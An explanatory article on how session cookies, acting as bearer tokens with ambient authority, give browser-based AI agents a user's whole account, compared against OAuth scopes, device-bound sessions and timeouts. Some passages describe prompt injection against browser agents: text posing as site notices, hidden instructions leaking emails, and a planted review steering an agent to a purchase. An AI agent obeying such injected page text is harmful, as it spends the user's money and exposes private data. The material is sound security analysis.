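# Why browser session cookies give AI agents all-or-nothing account authority

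## What does a browser agent receive when it works in a logged-in browser?

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by reading web pages, clicking, typing and navigating. Because it uses the same pages people do, it can in principle do any task a person can do in a browser, such as finding a hotel, filling in a form or copying figures from one business application into another. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Perplexity all offer browser agents. Many tasks worth delegating involve an account, because order histories, mailboxes and invoices require a login. Vendors have therefore built agents that work in browsers where the user has already logged in or can log in for the agent.

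A browser agent working in a logged-in browser gets the use of the user's session, the period during which a site treats requests from that browser as coming from the logged-in user. The site doesn't give the agent its own account or a list of permitted actions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to return a pair of shoes to an online shop. The agent needs to read one order and submit one return form. At a typical shop, the same login also lets it buy more shoes with the saved card, change the delivery address, cancel other orders and read years of past ones. Some shops ask for the password again before one or two of these actions, but nothing in the login records that the user only wanted a return. The login grants much more access than the task needs, and users have no everyday way to hand over less, largely because of web mechanisms that are decades older than browser agents.

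### How a site keeps track of a login

Browsers and web servers communicate through HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol. The browser sends a request, such as one for a customer's orders page, and the server sends back a response. The RFC Editor (2022), which publishes the internet's technical specifications, described HTTP as stateless when it announced the current standard. This means that nothing in the protocol ties one request to the one before. A shop that relied on HTTP alone could not connect a customer's request for the orders page with the password they typed ten seconds earlier.

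Cookies supply the connection. A cookie is a small piece of data that a server sends to a browser, and that the browser stores and sends back to the same server with later requests. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies*, part of a widely used reference for web developers, sets out a basic sign-in in four steps:

1. The user submits a username and password.
2. The server checks them and, if they are correct, responds with a cookie that contains a session ID.
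3. The user moves to another page on the site, and the browser sends the cookie along with the request.
4. The server checks the session ID. If the ID is still valid, the server returns the page made for that user; if not, it returns a generic page or asks for the password again.

The user enters a password once to log in, and the browser then sends a cookie in its place with each request. The IETF, which develops internet standards, describes the result in its *Protocol Action* on the revised cookie standard as a stateful session on top of a mostly stateless protocol.

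Developers often use "session cookie" to mean a cookie that the browser deletes when it closes. For agents, the relevant meaning is a cookie that identifies a logged-in session, whether or not the browser keeps it after closing.

A login settles authentication, which establishes who is making a request, but authorization separately determines what that person may do. At the shoe shop, the cookie identifies an account, and the shop then applies its own rules. The account can view an order if it placed that order, and it can return the shoes if the return period is still running. These rules would stop an agent from opening a stranger's order, but the shop doesn't check the request against the user's errand. Because an account's owner may do nearly everything in it, identifying the account mostly settles what the shop will allow. The shop identifies the account only by the cookie, and a cookie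 of this kind is normally a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it.

### What the agent does with a page

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a security study of four browser agents, describes a cycle that all such agents share. The agent gathers the content of the current page and sends it to a language model together with the user's task. The model returns an instruction, such as clicking a particular button. The agent carries it out, the page changes, and the cycle repeats. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) adds that a framework, the ordinary software around the model, converts the page into a form the model can take in. The model then returns one or more actions from a short list (navigate, click, type, finish), and the framework executes them in the browser. The user supplies the task once, at the start, and all later input comes from pages.

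Some browser agents read the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of the page's text, links, buttons and forms. This lets them pick out an exact button, but they can miss text that appears only inside an image. Others work from screenshots, and some combine the two. A browser agent works out its next step from the page it finds, whereas older automation with tools such as Selenium followed a fixed script and tended to need a new one whenever a site changed its layout.

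To return the shoes, the model might first receive the task and the text of the shop's front page, and respond with a click on "Your orders". The framework makes the click. The browser requests the orders page and attaches the session cookie, as it would for a person, and the shop sends back the list. The whole list goes to the model, including unrelated purchases. The model picks out the right order, the framework opens the return form, and a few steps later the browser submits it. None of these requests has to include the task or any sign that a model chose the action. According to Hossen, each request is authenticated as the user and reaches the application with a valid session.

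The model can do all this without seeing the password or the cookie. Amazon sued the search company Perplexity over its AI browser, Comet, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and four other organisations described one such design in a brief supporting Perplexity. They say Comet has three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant that operates inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers that decide what to do next. By their account, only the browser communicates with Amazon. It stores Amazon's login cookie on the user's device and sends it back on later visits, as Chrome and Firefox do, and the password never reaches Perplexity. Amazon alleges that Comet takes information from Amazon's pages and passes at least some of it to Perplexity's servers.

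The brief adds that Comet reaches private information, such as past purchases, only when a page displays it after the user has opened that page or told the assistant to open it. This may well be right about where the data is, but it limits the agent very little, since the agent's job is to open pages and the shoe return starts with a page of past purchases.

OpenAI's cloud browser also keeps passwords from the model. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user types them into a secure form that passes them directly to the browser, and ChatGPT then resumes the task in the signed-in session. This prevents the model from leaking the passwords, but it does not limit what the agent can do in the account afterwards.

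### Instructions from the page

The user's task and the text of the page reach the model together as language, so the model has to judge from wording and context which parts are instructions to follow and which are material to read. This design leaves the agent open to prompt injection, in which an AI system follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can attempt this, whether in a product review, a forum comment, an advertisement, an email or a shared document.

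Shapira and colleagues attacked agents with text that posed as help with the user's task, for example as a notice from the site. They report success rates of 80 to 100 per cent across several models of the time, and argue that blunt commands to ignore the user are not the most effective form of attack. Google's help page for the agent in Chrome, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, warns that hidden instructions could lead an agent to post private information from the user's emails on a public website, or to send the emails to an outside service.

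An attacker who plants a misleading review under a pair of shoes does not need the customer's password or cookie, because the agent that reads the review is already working in the customer's session. The harm the injected text can do therefore depends heavily on what that session permits. If the shop's login covered only one order and one return form, a successful injection could spoil the return and do little else at the shop. With an ordinary login, it could also reach the saved card and the address book.

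### Which logins the agent starts with

The number of sessions an agent can reach depends on where it runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish between agents that run in the user's own browser, in a fresh browser on the user's machine, and in a remote browser. Their 2025 scheme still sorts the products of late 2026 reasonably well, although several don't fit neatly into one category.

An agent that runs as a browser extension works in the user's existing profile, with its open tabs, cookies and logins. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes one such extension, Claude in Chrome, as working "with the accounts you're already signed in to". OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the Codex extension for tasks that need the user's signed-in state, and gives LinkedIn, Salesforce and Gmail as examples. At installation, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension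 "Read and change all your data on all websites". By August 2026, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* offered ChatGPT users the same arrangement as an option named "Chrome". Google's agent, Gemini Spark, can also work through the user's local Chrome, where Google says it can access all the sites the user can, including signed-in ones. With permission, it can also use passwords saved in Google's Password Manager, so it can start sessions that did not exist when the task began.

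Shapira and colleagues don't put AI browsers in a separate class, but for logins they belong with extensions, because the user signs in to sites in the same browser that the agent operates. Comet is a current example. According to aicentral's 2026 newsletter article *Open Sesame!*, it was available on iOS, Android, Mac and Windows by that spring. OpenAI also had an AI browser, Atlas, but announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that it would stop working on 9 August 2026, and pointed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome extension. Atlas had a logged-out mode that shows how much an agent's access to accounts depends on cookies. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in this mode didn't use existing cookies and didn't enter any account without the user's specific approval. The agent and the computer were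 the same as in the logged-in mode, yet OpenAI recommended the logged-out mode as a way to reduce the risk that an attacker could act as the user.

The software can start a fresh browser on the user's machine, with none of the user's cookies or saved passwords. The agent begins logged out of every site, though the user can sign in during the task. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app has its own state and, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, does not use the user's Chrome profile.

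Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks on a computer, has a built-in browser that also starts out separate and empty, but when it first opens, it offers to import cookies from the user's regular browser. Anthropic says that every site on the list is selected by default and that users can clear the ones they don't want, with banking, email and sign-in provider sites labelled and placed at the top. Copying a cookie is enough to copy a login, so a user who accepts the default list ends up with a separate browser that holds copies of their existing logins. The browser also remembers any login the user adds later, and Anthropic warns that these remain available to Claude in future sessions on that computer. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owner can switch the import off.

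**A remote browser** runs in isolation on the vendor's computers, so the agent has no access to the user's local files or existing logins. Some remote browsers can keep logins the user adds, and Shapira and colleagues call these semi-stateful. ChatGPT's cloud browser is now one of them, though it could not sign in to websites until 25 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The user signs in once through the form, and the login stays in the remote browser for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Gemini Spark may also use a separate remote browser, so it can start with all of the user's logins or none, depending on which browser it works in.

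For the shoe return, the three arrangements compare like this:

| Where the agent runs | Logins when the task starts | Logins after the return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own browser | The shop and every other site where the user is signed in | The same |
| A fresh local browser | None, apart from any the user imported or added earlier | Those, plus the shop if the browser keeps logins |
| A remote browser that keeps logins | None on first use | The shop, until the login expires or the user clears it |

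If an agent goes wrong during the return, it may be able to reach the mailbox and the bank from the user's own browser, but only the shop from a remote browser on its first task. Using a remote browser therefore greatly limits how many accounts the agent can enter. It doesn't limit what the agent can do inside each one, because signing in to the shop there gives the same sort of session as at home, with the saved card, address and order history.

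Vendors add their own limits. Codex asks for permission before it uses each new website, but the permission applies to the whole host (the site's name in the address bar), so the user can only let it into the shop or keep it out. Other rules cover specific actions. ChatGPT's cloud browser is designed to ask for confirmation before a payment or booking, and Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases, whatever permissions the user has set. If these rules hold, the agent returning the shoes will not buy another pair. But only the vendor's software enforces them, and the session at the shop would still permit the purchase.

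## Why does a session cookie carry the whole account?

An agent asked to return one pair of shoes can usually buy another pair in the same session. The HTTP messages below, between a browser and an imaginary shop, show why. They leave out headers that don't affect what the customer may do.

### The return as HTTP messages

The customer logs in by filling in a form. The browser sends the contents as a POST request, the usual type for submitting something to a server:

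```
POST /login HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example

user=ana&password=(the customer's password)
```

The server checks the password. If it is correct, the server makes up a random identifier, files it next to the customer's account number, and sends it to the browser in a Set-Cookie header:

```
HTTP/1.1 303 See Other
Location: /account
Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42; Path=/; Secure; HttpOnly
```

The cookie's name is SID, and its value is the sixteen characters after the equals sign. Both come from an example in *Cookies*, the revised cookie standard (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025). Sixteen hexadecimal digits allow 2^64 values, or about 18 quintillion, so nobody is likely to guess one that the server picked at random. The value doesn't contain the customer's name, password or permissions. According to *Cookies*, servers commonly leave such details out of the cookie to limit the damage if someone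 learns its value, which is useful only for dealing with that one server.

When the agent opens the page for the shoe order, the browser sends the cookie and no password:

```
GET /orders/5512 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42
```

The server handles it in three steps:

1. It looks up the identifier in its session records and finds customer 8841.
2. It looks up order 5512 and finds the number of the customer who placed it.
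3. It compares the two numbers. If they match, it sends the page.

The agent then fills in the return form, and the browser submits it:

```
POST /orders/5512/return HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42

item=shoes&reason=too-small
```

The server goes through the same lookup, and also checks that the return period is still running. Now suppose that the agent had gone wrong and bought a second pair:

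```
POST /checkout HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42

item=shoes&quantity=1&card=saved
```

The server would find customer 8841 again, and would check whether customer 8841 may buy shoes with the saved card. Of course they may.

The shop's decision in all of these cases has the same form:

```
allowed = rule(account(cookie), action, object)
```

The cookie identifies the account, and the rest of the request specifies the action and the object, such as returning order 5512. The server doesn't receive the user's instruction to return the shoes, because the user gave it to the agent and the browser's request has no field for it. The request also doesn't identify who is operating the account, so the server applies the same rule, with the same result, to the customer, a relative at the same keyboard or a language model.

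Real requests carry more than this. For instance, one header identifies the browser software, and a shop can combine it with other signals to guess whether a program is at work. The shop may block or slow down a visitor based on that guess. But it doesn't usually use the guess to decide what customer 8841 may do, and the guess wouldn't reveal what the customer had asked for.

### Possession is enough

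The term "bearer token" comes from OAuth, a family of standards for giving applications access to accounts. RFC 6750, the 2012 standard on bearer tokens by Michael Jones and Dick Hardt, defines one as a security token that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it. The holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key. The standard covers OAuth tokens, but an ordinary session cookie also fits the definition. If a thief copies the SID value and sends it from another computer, the shop's lookup still finds customer 8841.

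Encryption doesn't change this, because a thief can use a stolen cookie without reading its value. Bingler and colleagues recommend that servers encrypt and sign cookie contents, but point out that an attacker can still move a cookie from one browser to another or send it again later.

The definition of a bearer token requires only that every holder can do the same things with it, so a token could give access to only one order. A session cookie gives broad access because the shop uses it to look up a customer and wrote its access rules for customers.

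### What the cookie attributes limit

The words after the value in the Set-Cookie line are attributes, which are instructions to the browser about handling the cookie. Web developers spend a good deal of effort on setting them correctly, so they might seem to be the place to restrict an agent. Bingler and colleagues describe six that matter here:

| Attribute | Instruction to the browser | What it limits |
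| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | Send the cookie to this domain and its subdomains; if absent, only to the host that set it | Where the cookie goes |
| Path | Send the cookie only with requests for this part of the site | Where the cookie goes |
| Secure | Send the cookie only over a secure connection, typically an encrypted one | How it travels |
| HttpOnly | Keep the cookie away from scripts on the page | Which software can read it |
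| SameSite | Send or withhold the cookie when another site starts the request | When the browser attaches it |
| Max-Age | Discard the cookie after this many seconds | How long it lasts |

None of these attributes limits what the shop will do once it receives the cookie. In the standard, a cookie's "scope" is how long, to which servers and over which types of connection the browser should return it. An OAuth scope limits what a credential may be used for, and cookies have no attribute for that.

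The Path attribute comes closest to limiting a cookie to one task. A shop could set a cookie with the path `/orders/5512/return`, and the browser would then leave it out of requests to the checkout. But only the browser would enforce this limit. Browsers send back a cookie's name and value without its attributes, so the server can't tell from the request which paths the cookie was for. Anyone who sent the same value to the checkout by other means would get in, unless the shop had kept its own record of the restriction. Bingler and colleagues say that sites can't rely on Path for security. Shops also have little reason to try, since they want one login to work across the whole site, and `Path=/` achieves that.

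A shop can't limit a cookie to one task by inventing an attribute such as `Task=return-only`, because browsers ignore attributes they don't recognise and keep the rest of the cookie. The standard has the browser store twelve fields for each cookie, including its name, value, domain, path and several dates, but none for its purpose or for the program that may use it.

These rules are old. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) is the version known as RFC 6265, and the IETF approved its revision by Bingler and colleagues on 2 December 2025. As of early October 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the revision has an RFC number, which would mark its formal publication. An undated RFC Editor queue listing showed it in editing, with a document about OAuth waiting on it. In May 2026 the HTTP working group issued a draft intended to replace both versions, and the announcement, *I-D Action* (IETF,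 2026), still used the revision's working name, 6265bis. The OAuth document was published on 21 August, according to *BCP 212, RFC 10017 on OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* (RFC Editor, 2026), so it is quite likely that the cookie revision has been published too, or soon will be.

The number makes little difference to agents, because the revision mainly records what browsers and servers already do. Mike West, one of its editors, told the RFC Editor that cookies are a compromise between something like principle and the behaviour web developers depend on. He wrote that not everything about them is "what we'd have chosen today".

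The cookie format is only partly responsible, because the standard leaves the meaning of a cookie's value to the server. A shop could store "returns only" next to an identifier in its session records and refuse any other request from that session. Bingler and colleagues suggest that a site issue one cookie for reading and another for making changes. If the second cookie is missing, the site asks the user to log in again before it changes anything. The purpose is to let links from other sites open a user's pages without letting them alter anything.

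This design wouldn't restrict an agent that clicks around the shop's own pages, because the browser treats those clicks as coming from the same site and sends both cookies. To limit the agent to reading, the user would need a way to withhold the cookie that allows changes, and the proposal doesn't include one.

### How an OAuth token narrows access

With OAuth, a user can give an application a narrower credential, one that covers only part of an account, without sharing the password. Under the main standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the application requests scopes, the user approves, and the service issues an access token limited to them. Each service defines its own scopes. Google Calendar, for example, has one scope that lets an application read calendars and another that also lets it change them.

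Suppose that the shoe shop had an API, an interface for programs, with the scopes `orders:read` and `returns:create`, and that the customer gave the agent a token with both. The agent could read the order and submit the return. If a planted review then persuaded it to buy a second pair, it would send something like this:

```
POST /purchases HTTP/1.1
Host: api.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer q8Zt41vLxw

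item=shoes&quantity=1&card=saved
```

And the shop would refuse, in the form that RFC 6750 lays down:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                  scope="purchases:create"
```

The request is nearly the same as the one that succeeded with the cookie, and the customer has as much right as before to buy shoes. The shop refuses because its rule now has another condition:

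```
allowed = rule(account(token), action, object)
          and action is within scopes(token)
```

OAuth also provides some of the missing information about who is acting. The service issues the token to a particular application, so the shop can record which requests came from the agent and which came from the customer's own browser. The customer could also cancel the agent's token without logging out.

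A scope is only as narrow as the service makes it. With `returns:create`, the agent could send back everything the customer bought last month, and with `orders:read` it could go through years of purchases. The token in this example is also still a bearer token, so a thief who copied it could use it, though not to buy anything. Scopes would therefore prevent the worst outcomes at the shoe shop, even though they don't limit access to exactly one errand. But few shops offer their customers an interface with scoped tokens, so the agent uses the website and gets the session.

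### Ambient authority

With OAuth, the application has to pick out a token and put it in the request, whereas the browser attaches cookies automatically. Before each request, the browser applies the standard's tests to its stored cookies, checking whether the host and path match, whether the connection is secure enough, and whether SameSite allows the cookie. It attaches every cookie that passes, including HttpOnly cookies, which scripts can't read. The browser does not test whether a person or a program caused the request.

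An agent can use a cookie that it never sees. When the agent clicks "Submit return", the browser looks up the cookie and sends it.

Permission that attaches to a request in this way is called ambient authority, a term Bingler and colleagues use in the security section of the cookie standard. They trace the difficulty to the separation of designation (choosing what to act on) from authorization (the right to act on it). In the return request, the address designates order 5512 and the cookie supplies the authorization. If an outsider can influence the address, the browser will add the user's authorization to the outsider's choice. They had in mind cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website causes a visitor's browser to send requests to another site, and they note that the outsider doesn't need to know what the cookie contains.

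The problem is also called the confused deputy, a name from a short article that Norm Hardy published in 1988. Hardy tells a story, true apart from some details, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One day a customer named the billing file as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write in that directory, found that it was, and let it overwrite the billing records.

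The compiler didn't need to touch the billing file, which was off limits to the customer. The problem arose because the compiler acted for both the customer and the company. It took a file name from the customer and used the company's permission, and when it asked to open the file, it had no way to indicate whose permission to use.

A browser agent is in a similar position. Its permission comes from the user's session, but its choices about where to click come partly from the user and partly from the pages it reads. If a planted review leads the agent to the checkout, the browser sends the user's cookie with a purchase the reviewer chose. The shop correctly confirms that the customer may buy the shoes, just as Tymshare's system correctly confirmed that the compiler could write to the directory. The agent's case is arguably harder because a language model receives the user's request and the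 page's text together, whereas Hardy's compiler received the file name as a separate input and could at least have treated it as untrusted.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to an object that includes permission to use it. If the compiler had required the customer to supply a capability for the output file, the attack would have failed, because the customer had no capability for the billing records. Bingler and colleagues mention a web version of this idea, which puts the secret in the address instead of a cookie. A shop could email its customer a link that contains a long random string and opens the return form for order 5512 without a login. An agent with only this link, in a browser logged out of the shop, could return the shoes and do nothing else there.

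The paper describes this approach as "not a panacea". A link can leak through a forwarded email or a browser history, and whoever finds it can use it. For agents, the approach also requires somebody to know in advance what the task will involve. One link can cover a return, but not a request to find the cheapest way to replace worn-out shoes, because the agent has to decide along the way which pages and actions it needs.

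### Binding the cookie to one computer

Session cookies work for anyone who holds them, and browser makers have recently done a good deal to address the risk that malware will steal them. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware, such as the LummaC2 family, that copies cookies out of the browser and sends them to a criminal's server, where others may buy them. The theft happens after login, so a code from the user's phone doesn't prevent it. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* made this point in April 2024, when the company proposed a remedy.

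The remedy, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), ties the session to a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key can produce proofs that anyone with the public key can check but cannot forge. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, explains the procedure for sites that adopt it:

1. When the user logs in, the site's response includes a header that asks Chrome to start a bound session.
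2. Chrome creates a key pair. On Windows it protects the private key with the Trusted Platform Module, a security component in the computer, and it sends the public key to the site.
3. The site stores the public key with the session and sends back its settings for the session, in which an ordinary but short-lived cookie authenticates requests.
4. When this cookie is about to expire, Chrome contacts the site for a new one. The site can send a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer.
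5. If the answer is correct, the site issues a fresh cookie. If it isn't, the site can refuse.

A thief can still copy the cookie, and the copy may work until it expires. After that, the thief needs a new one and can't get it from another machine, because the private key can't leave the user's computer. The cookie is still what RFC 6750 calls a bearer token, but it is short-lived, and renewing it requires proof of possession of the private key, which using a bearer token does not. Requests between renewals are unchanged, so sites don't have to rebuild everything that relies on cookies.

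On 9 April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues announced that DBSC was publicly available in Chrome 146 on Windows, with macOS to follow. (Rubery's post gives the version as Chrome 145.) On 28 May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced its general availability in Chrome on Windows for the company's own services. It is on by default for business customers, whose administrators can't turn it off, and Google also offers it for personal accounts. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in theft of protected sessions but give no figures. Other sites have to add the registration and renewal steps themselves, so the shoe shop's cookie is bound only if the shop has added them.

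DBSC changes very little for an agent running in the user's own Chrome. The private key is on that computer, and Chrome renews the cookie in the background while the agent works. In its 2024 proposal, Google expected DBSC to force thieves to act locally on the user's device, where security software has a better chance of catching them. The agent already acts locally, with the user's consent. These announcements don't mention agents, but the check probably couldn't stop one, because it establishes which device holds the session, not who is clicking or why.

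Binding a session to a key may matter more for agents that start from copied cookies. Claude Cowork's built-in browser, for example, can import cookies from the user's regular browser. If the shop had bound its session to a key held by Chrome, an imported cookie would probably work only until it expired, and the user would then have to sign in again in the new browser. That would inconvenience the user but limit how far one login spreads. Binding would make no difference to a remote browser where the user signs in directly, because that session begins on the vendor's machine and would be bound to that machine.

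### Accounts with roles

In a service used at work, a session cookie may give an agent only a small part of the authority over the company's account, because users have different permissions. Unlike the shoe shop, which has one kind of customer, an accounting service might let an owner do everything, a bookkeeper enter invoices and an auditor only read. If an agent working in the bookkeeper's session tries to add an administrator, the server identifies the bookkeeper from the cookie and refuses.

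An agent using a bookkeeper's session cookie has all of the bookkeeper's permissions. A bookkeeper who asks the agent to find one unpaid invoice also lets it enter new invoices and change old ones. An owner who makes the same request lets it add users and replace the company's bank details. The role restricts the agent exactly as much as it restricts the person, and it has to cover the person's whole job.

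A company can get closer to least privilege by creating a separate user with a read-only role and having the agent log in as that user. The session then permits little more than the task needs, and the service's records show the agent under its own name. This is probably the best arrangement that ordinary logins allow. But an administrator has to set it up, the company may have to pay for another user, and it works only if the service has a role that suits the task. Someone returning shoes can't do this, because shops don't let customers add users with fewer permissions to their accounts.

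Some services let a user change roles without a second login. In the Amazon Web Services console, a user can switch to a role with fewer permissions, giving up their own until they switch back. This works much like a scope for the session, and it shows that a website can offer one. But an agent working in the same browser can click the control for switching back, which restores the user's own permissions.

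## How long does a login stay usable?

A session cookie lets an agent use the customer's whole account until the session ends, which is often long after the agent has finished its task. The session ends when the browser deletes its copy of the cookie or the server stops accepting it. The browser and server have separate time limits, so a login can last for months only if both limits are that long.

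### The browser's date and the server's limits

A cookie with a Max-Age or Expires attribute is persistent, which means that the browser keeps it through restarts until the stated time. The shoe shop's cookie had neither attribute. To create a 30-day login, the shop would add the number of seconds in 30 days:

```
Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42; Path=/; Secure; HttpOnly; Max-Age=2592000
```

Without an Expires or Max-Age attribute, the browser deletes the cookie when "the current session is over", and Bingler and colleagues let each browser define when that is. A browser that reopens tabs from the previous day may also restore their logins, so closing the window doesn't reliably log anyone out.

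The server can set two time limits of its own. An idle timeout ends a session after a period without activity, and an absolute timeout ends it a fixed time after login, regardless of activity. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, calls these the inactivity and overall timeouts. Activity restarts the idle timeout, a new login restarts both, and the session ends when either runs out.

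NIST also forbids sites from relying on a cookie's expiry date to enforce these limits. Only the browser enforces that date, as with the Path attribute, so the server needs its own record of when the session should end.

### How a 30-day login lasts for years

A site can move the expiry date forward whenever the customer uses the account. This is called sliding renewal. The table compares sliding renewal with a fixed limit for a customer who logs in to the shoe shop on 1 March 2026.

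| Date | Event | Expiry with sliding renewal | Expiry with a fixed 30-day limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | The customer logs in | 31 March | 31 March |
| 20 March | The customer checks a delivery | 19 April | 31 March |
| 15 April | The agent returns the shoes | 15 May | Already expired; a new login lasts until 15 May |
| 10 May | The customer looks at sandals | 9 June | 15 May |

With sliding renewal, the login from the password entered on 1 March still works in June and could keep working for years. It lapses only if nobody uses the account for 30 days. Developers can set this up easily. In Django, a common toolkit for building websites, UT Austin advises developers who want to keep active users logged in to switch on a single setting.

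The shop counts the agent's visits as use, so an agent that checks for price drops every Monday would keep the login active indefinitely, even if the customer never came back. An agent that runs on the first of each month would lose the login, because one renewed on 1 March expires on 31 March, a day before the next visit.

### The 400-day cap

Cookies could once carry expiry dates thousands of years away. Chivukula (2022), in *Intent to Ship*, announced that Chrome would cap cookie lifetimes at 400 days, in line with a draft of the revised cookie standard. The drafters chose 400 days as a round number close to 13 months, so that people would stay logged in to sites they visit about once a year, for example to pick health insurance benefits. About 20 per cent of the cookies set in Chrome had expiry dates more than 400 days away. Half of those were set to last two years, and a quarter were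 set to last ten years or more.

Apple's John Wilander supported the limit in his reply to Chivukula's *Request for position* (2022), but pointed out that some annual tasks are done more than 13 months apart. Someone who files taxes early one year and late the next may go about 440 days between filings.

The 400-day cap restarts whenever the site sets the cookie again. Chivukula told Yoav Weiss, another Chromium developer, that a visit alone does not restart it. But a site can set the cookie on every visit, as their colleague Mike Taylor noted in the same discussion. If it does, the browser will let someone who visits once a year stay logged in indefinitely, so any tighter limit has to come from the server.

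### What NIST and OWASP recommend

NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, July 2025) set time limits on logins at three levels, in the chapter *Authentication Assurance Levels*. Level 1 requires only a password. Level 2 requires two factors, such as a password and a device, and level 3 requires a phishing-resistant cryptographic key that nobody can export.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for web developers, bases its recommended timeout ranges on the value of the application and says every session should have an absolute timeout. Mason quotes the ranges and the rule in *Limit user session time*, a corporate customer's request to a software supplier. *The web server must set an absolute session timeout value* (STIG Viewer, 2025) gives a maximum of eight hours for the US Defense Department's web servers.

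| Guidance | Absolute limit | Idle limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST level 1 | 30 days | None required |
| NIST level 2 | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| NIST level 3 | 12 hours | 15 minutes |
| OWASP, low-risk applications | Required, with no single figure | 15 to 30 minutes |
| OWASP, high-value applications | Required, with no single figure | 2 to 5 minutes |
| US Defense Department web servers | 8 hours | Not part of this rule |

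Most of the NIST figures are recommendations, but the 12-hour limit at level 3 is mandatory. Persistent login cookies survive a browser restart, which NIST recommends against for session secrets that work as bearer tokens. It makes an exception for sessions tied to a device's key.

US federal agencies must use at least level 2 when they make personal information available online. These rules don't bind a shoe shop, but a shop that followed them would ask customers for two factors and a new login every day, because their accounts contain addresses and order histories.

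The official limits have become looser over time. An earlier edition of NIST's *Authenticator Assurance Levels* required a new login at level 2 every 12 hours, or after 30 minutes without activity. The 2025 edition doubled these limits to 24 hours and one hour. OWASP has also loosened its limits, at least in part. Its checklist for testing applications, in a copy by G5 Cybersecurity, adopts NIST's timeouts, which it acknowledges are much longer than security standards traditionally permitted.

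Official figures for ordinary logins at the large email, shopping, code-hosting and banking services are hard to find. The blog post *Short session expiration does not help security* describes Gmail and GitHub as keeping people logged in "seemingly forever", which fits most people's experience. Many banks, however, log customers out after a few idle minutes. Bingler and colleagues suggest two weeks as a reasonable expiry for a typical session identifier. Two weeks is far longer than OWASP's idle limits, and a site that renews the cookie on every visit can follow this advice without ever asking a regular customer to re-enter the password.

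### The case for long sessions

Large sites have good reasons to ignore the shorter limits. A shopper asked for a password at checkout may give up on the purchase, and one who has forgotten it may need customer support. Short limits also mean frequent logins for people with many accounts. Most people manage tens or even hundreds, according to *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (Krause, Suray and colleagues, 2025). Someone who regularly used 100 accounts, each with a 30-day absolute limit, would have to log in more than three times a day on average. OWASP's idle limits would require far more logins.

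Frequent login prompts can also weaken security. People who type a password many times a day are more likely to choose an easy one and less likely to notice when the page asking for it is fake. NIST makes a related argument for sessions, saying that users would look for workarounds if they had to present their credentials continually.

The blog post goes further and argues that short idle timeouts don't stop the attacks they are meant to stop. A thief can use a stolen session cookie immediately, then keep the session active by sending requests. I find this mostly convincing for idle timeouts.

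An absolute timeout is a stronger safeguard than an idle timeout in one respect, because a thief cannot postpone it by keeping the session active. However, developers may find it harder to add. OWASP's undated page *Periodic Table of Vulnerabilities Insufficient Session Expiration* notes that most web frameworks support idle timeouts but few support absolute ones.

The usual case for long sessions assumes that the person at the keyboard is the customer. Idle timeouts exist largely because that assumption can be wrong. An older version of NIST's *Session Management* explains that they are short because someone else may take over a computer while its user is at lunch. An agent that keeps clicking while the user is away can prevent the timeout without any attack, because the server restarts the clock whenever there is activity. An absolute timeout would still end the session in this case too.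 The Defense Department rule gives a runaway process as an example of what its eight-hour limit would cut off.

### Logging out and changing the password

A user can log out before the session times out. In a thorough logout, the site deletes the browser's cookie by setting it again with an expiry date in the past, and also deletes or invalidates its own record of the session. If the site only deletes the cookie, the user sees a login page, but any other copy of the cookie still works.

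*An Expressive Model for the Web Infrastructure* (2014) used a mathematical model to analyze BrowserID, a system for logging in to many sites through one service. The paper found that the service's own cookie remained after the user closed the browser, even if they had chosen a temporary session and had logged out of the site they were visiting. It proposed limiting the cookie to the browser session.

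Krause and colleagues created accounts on 111 highly ranked websites between September 2024 and February 2025, and two researchers independently changed and reset the password on each. Only 8 of 96 sites told users that changing the password would end all sessions, and 7 of 109 said so for a reset. The researchers recorded what the sites told users but did not try old cookies afterwards, so some sites may end sessions without mentioning it. Still, a user who changes a password to shut somebody out usually can't tell whether it has worked. The number of large sites that still accept an old cookie after a logout or password change is unconfirmed.

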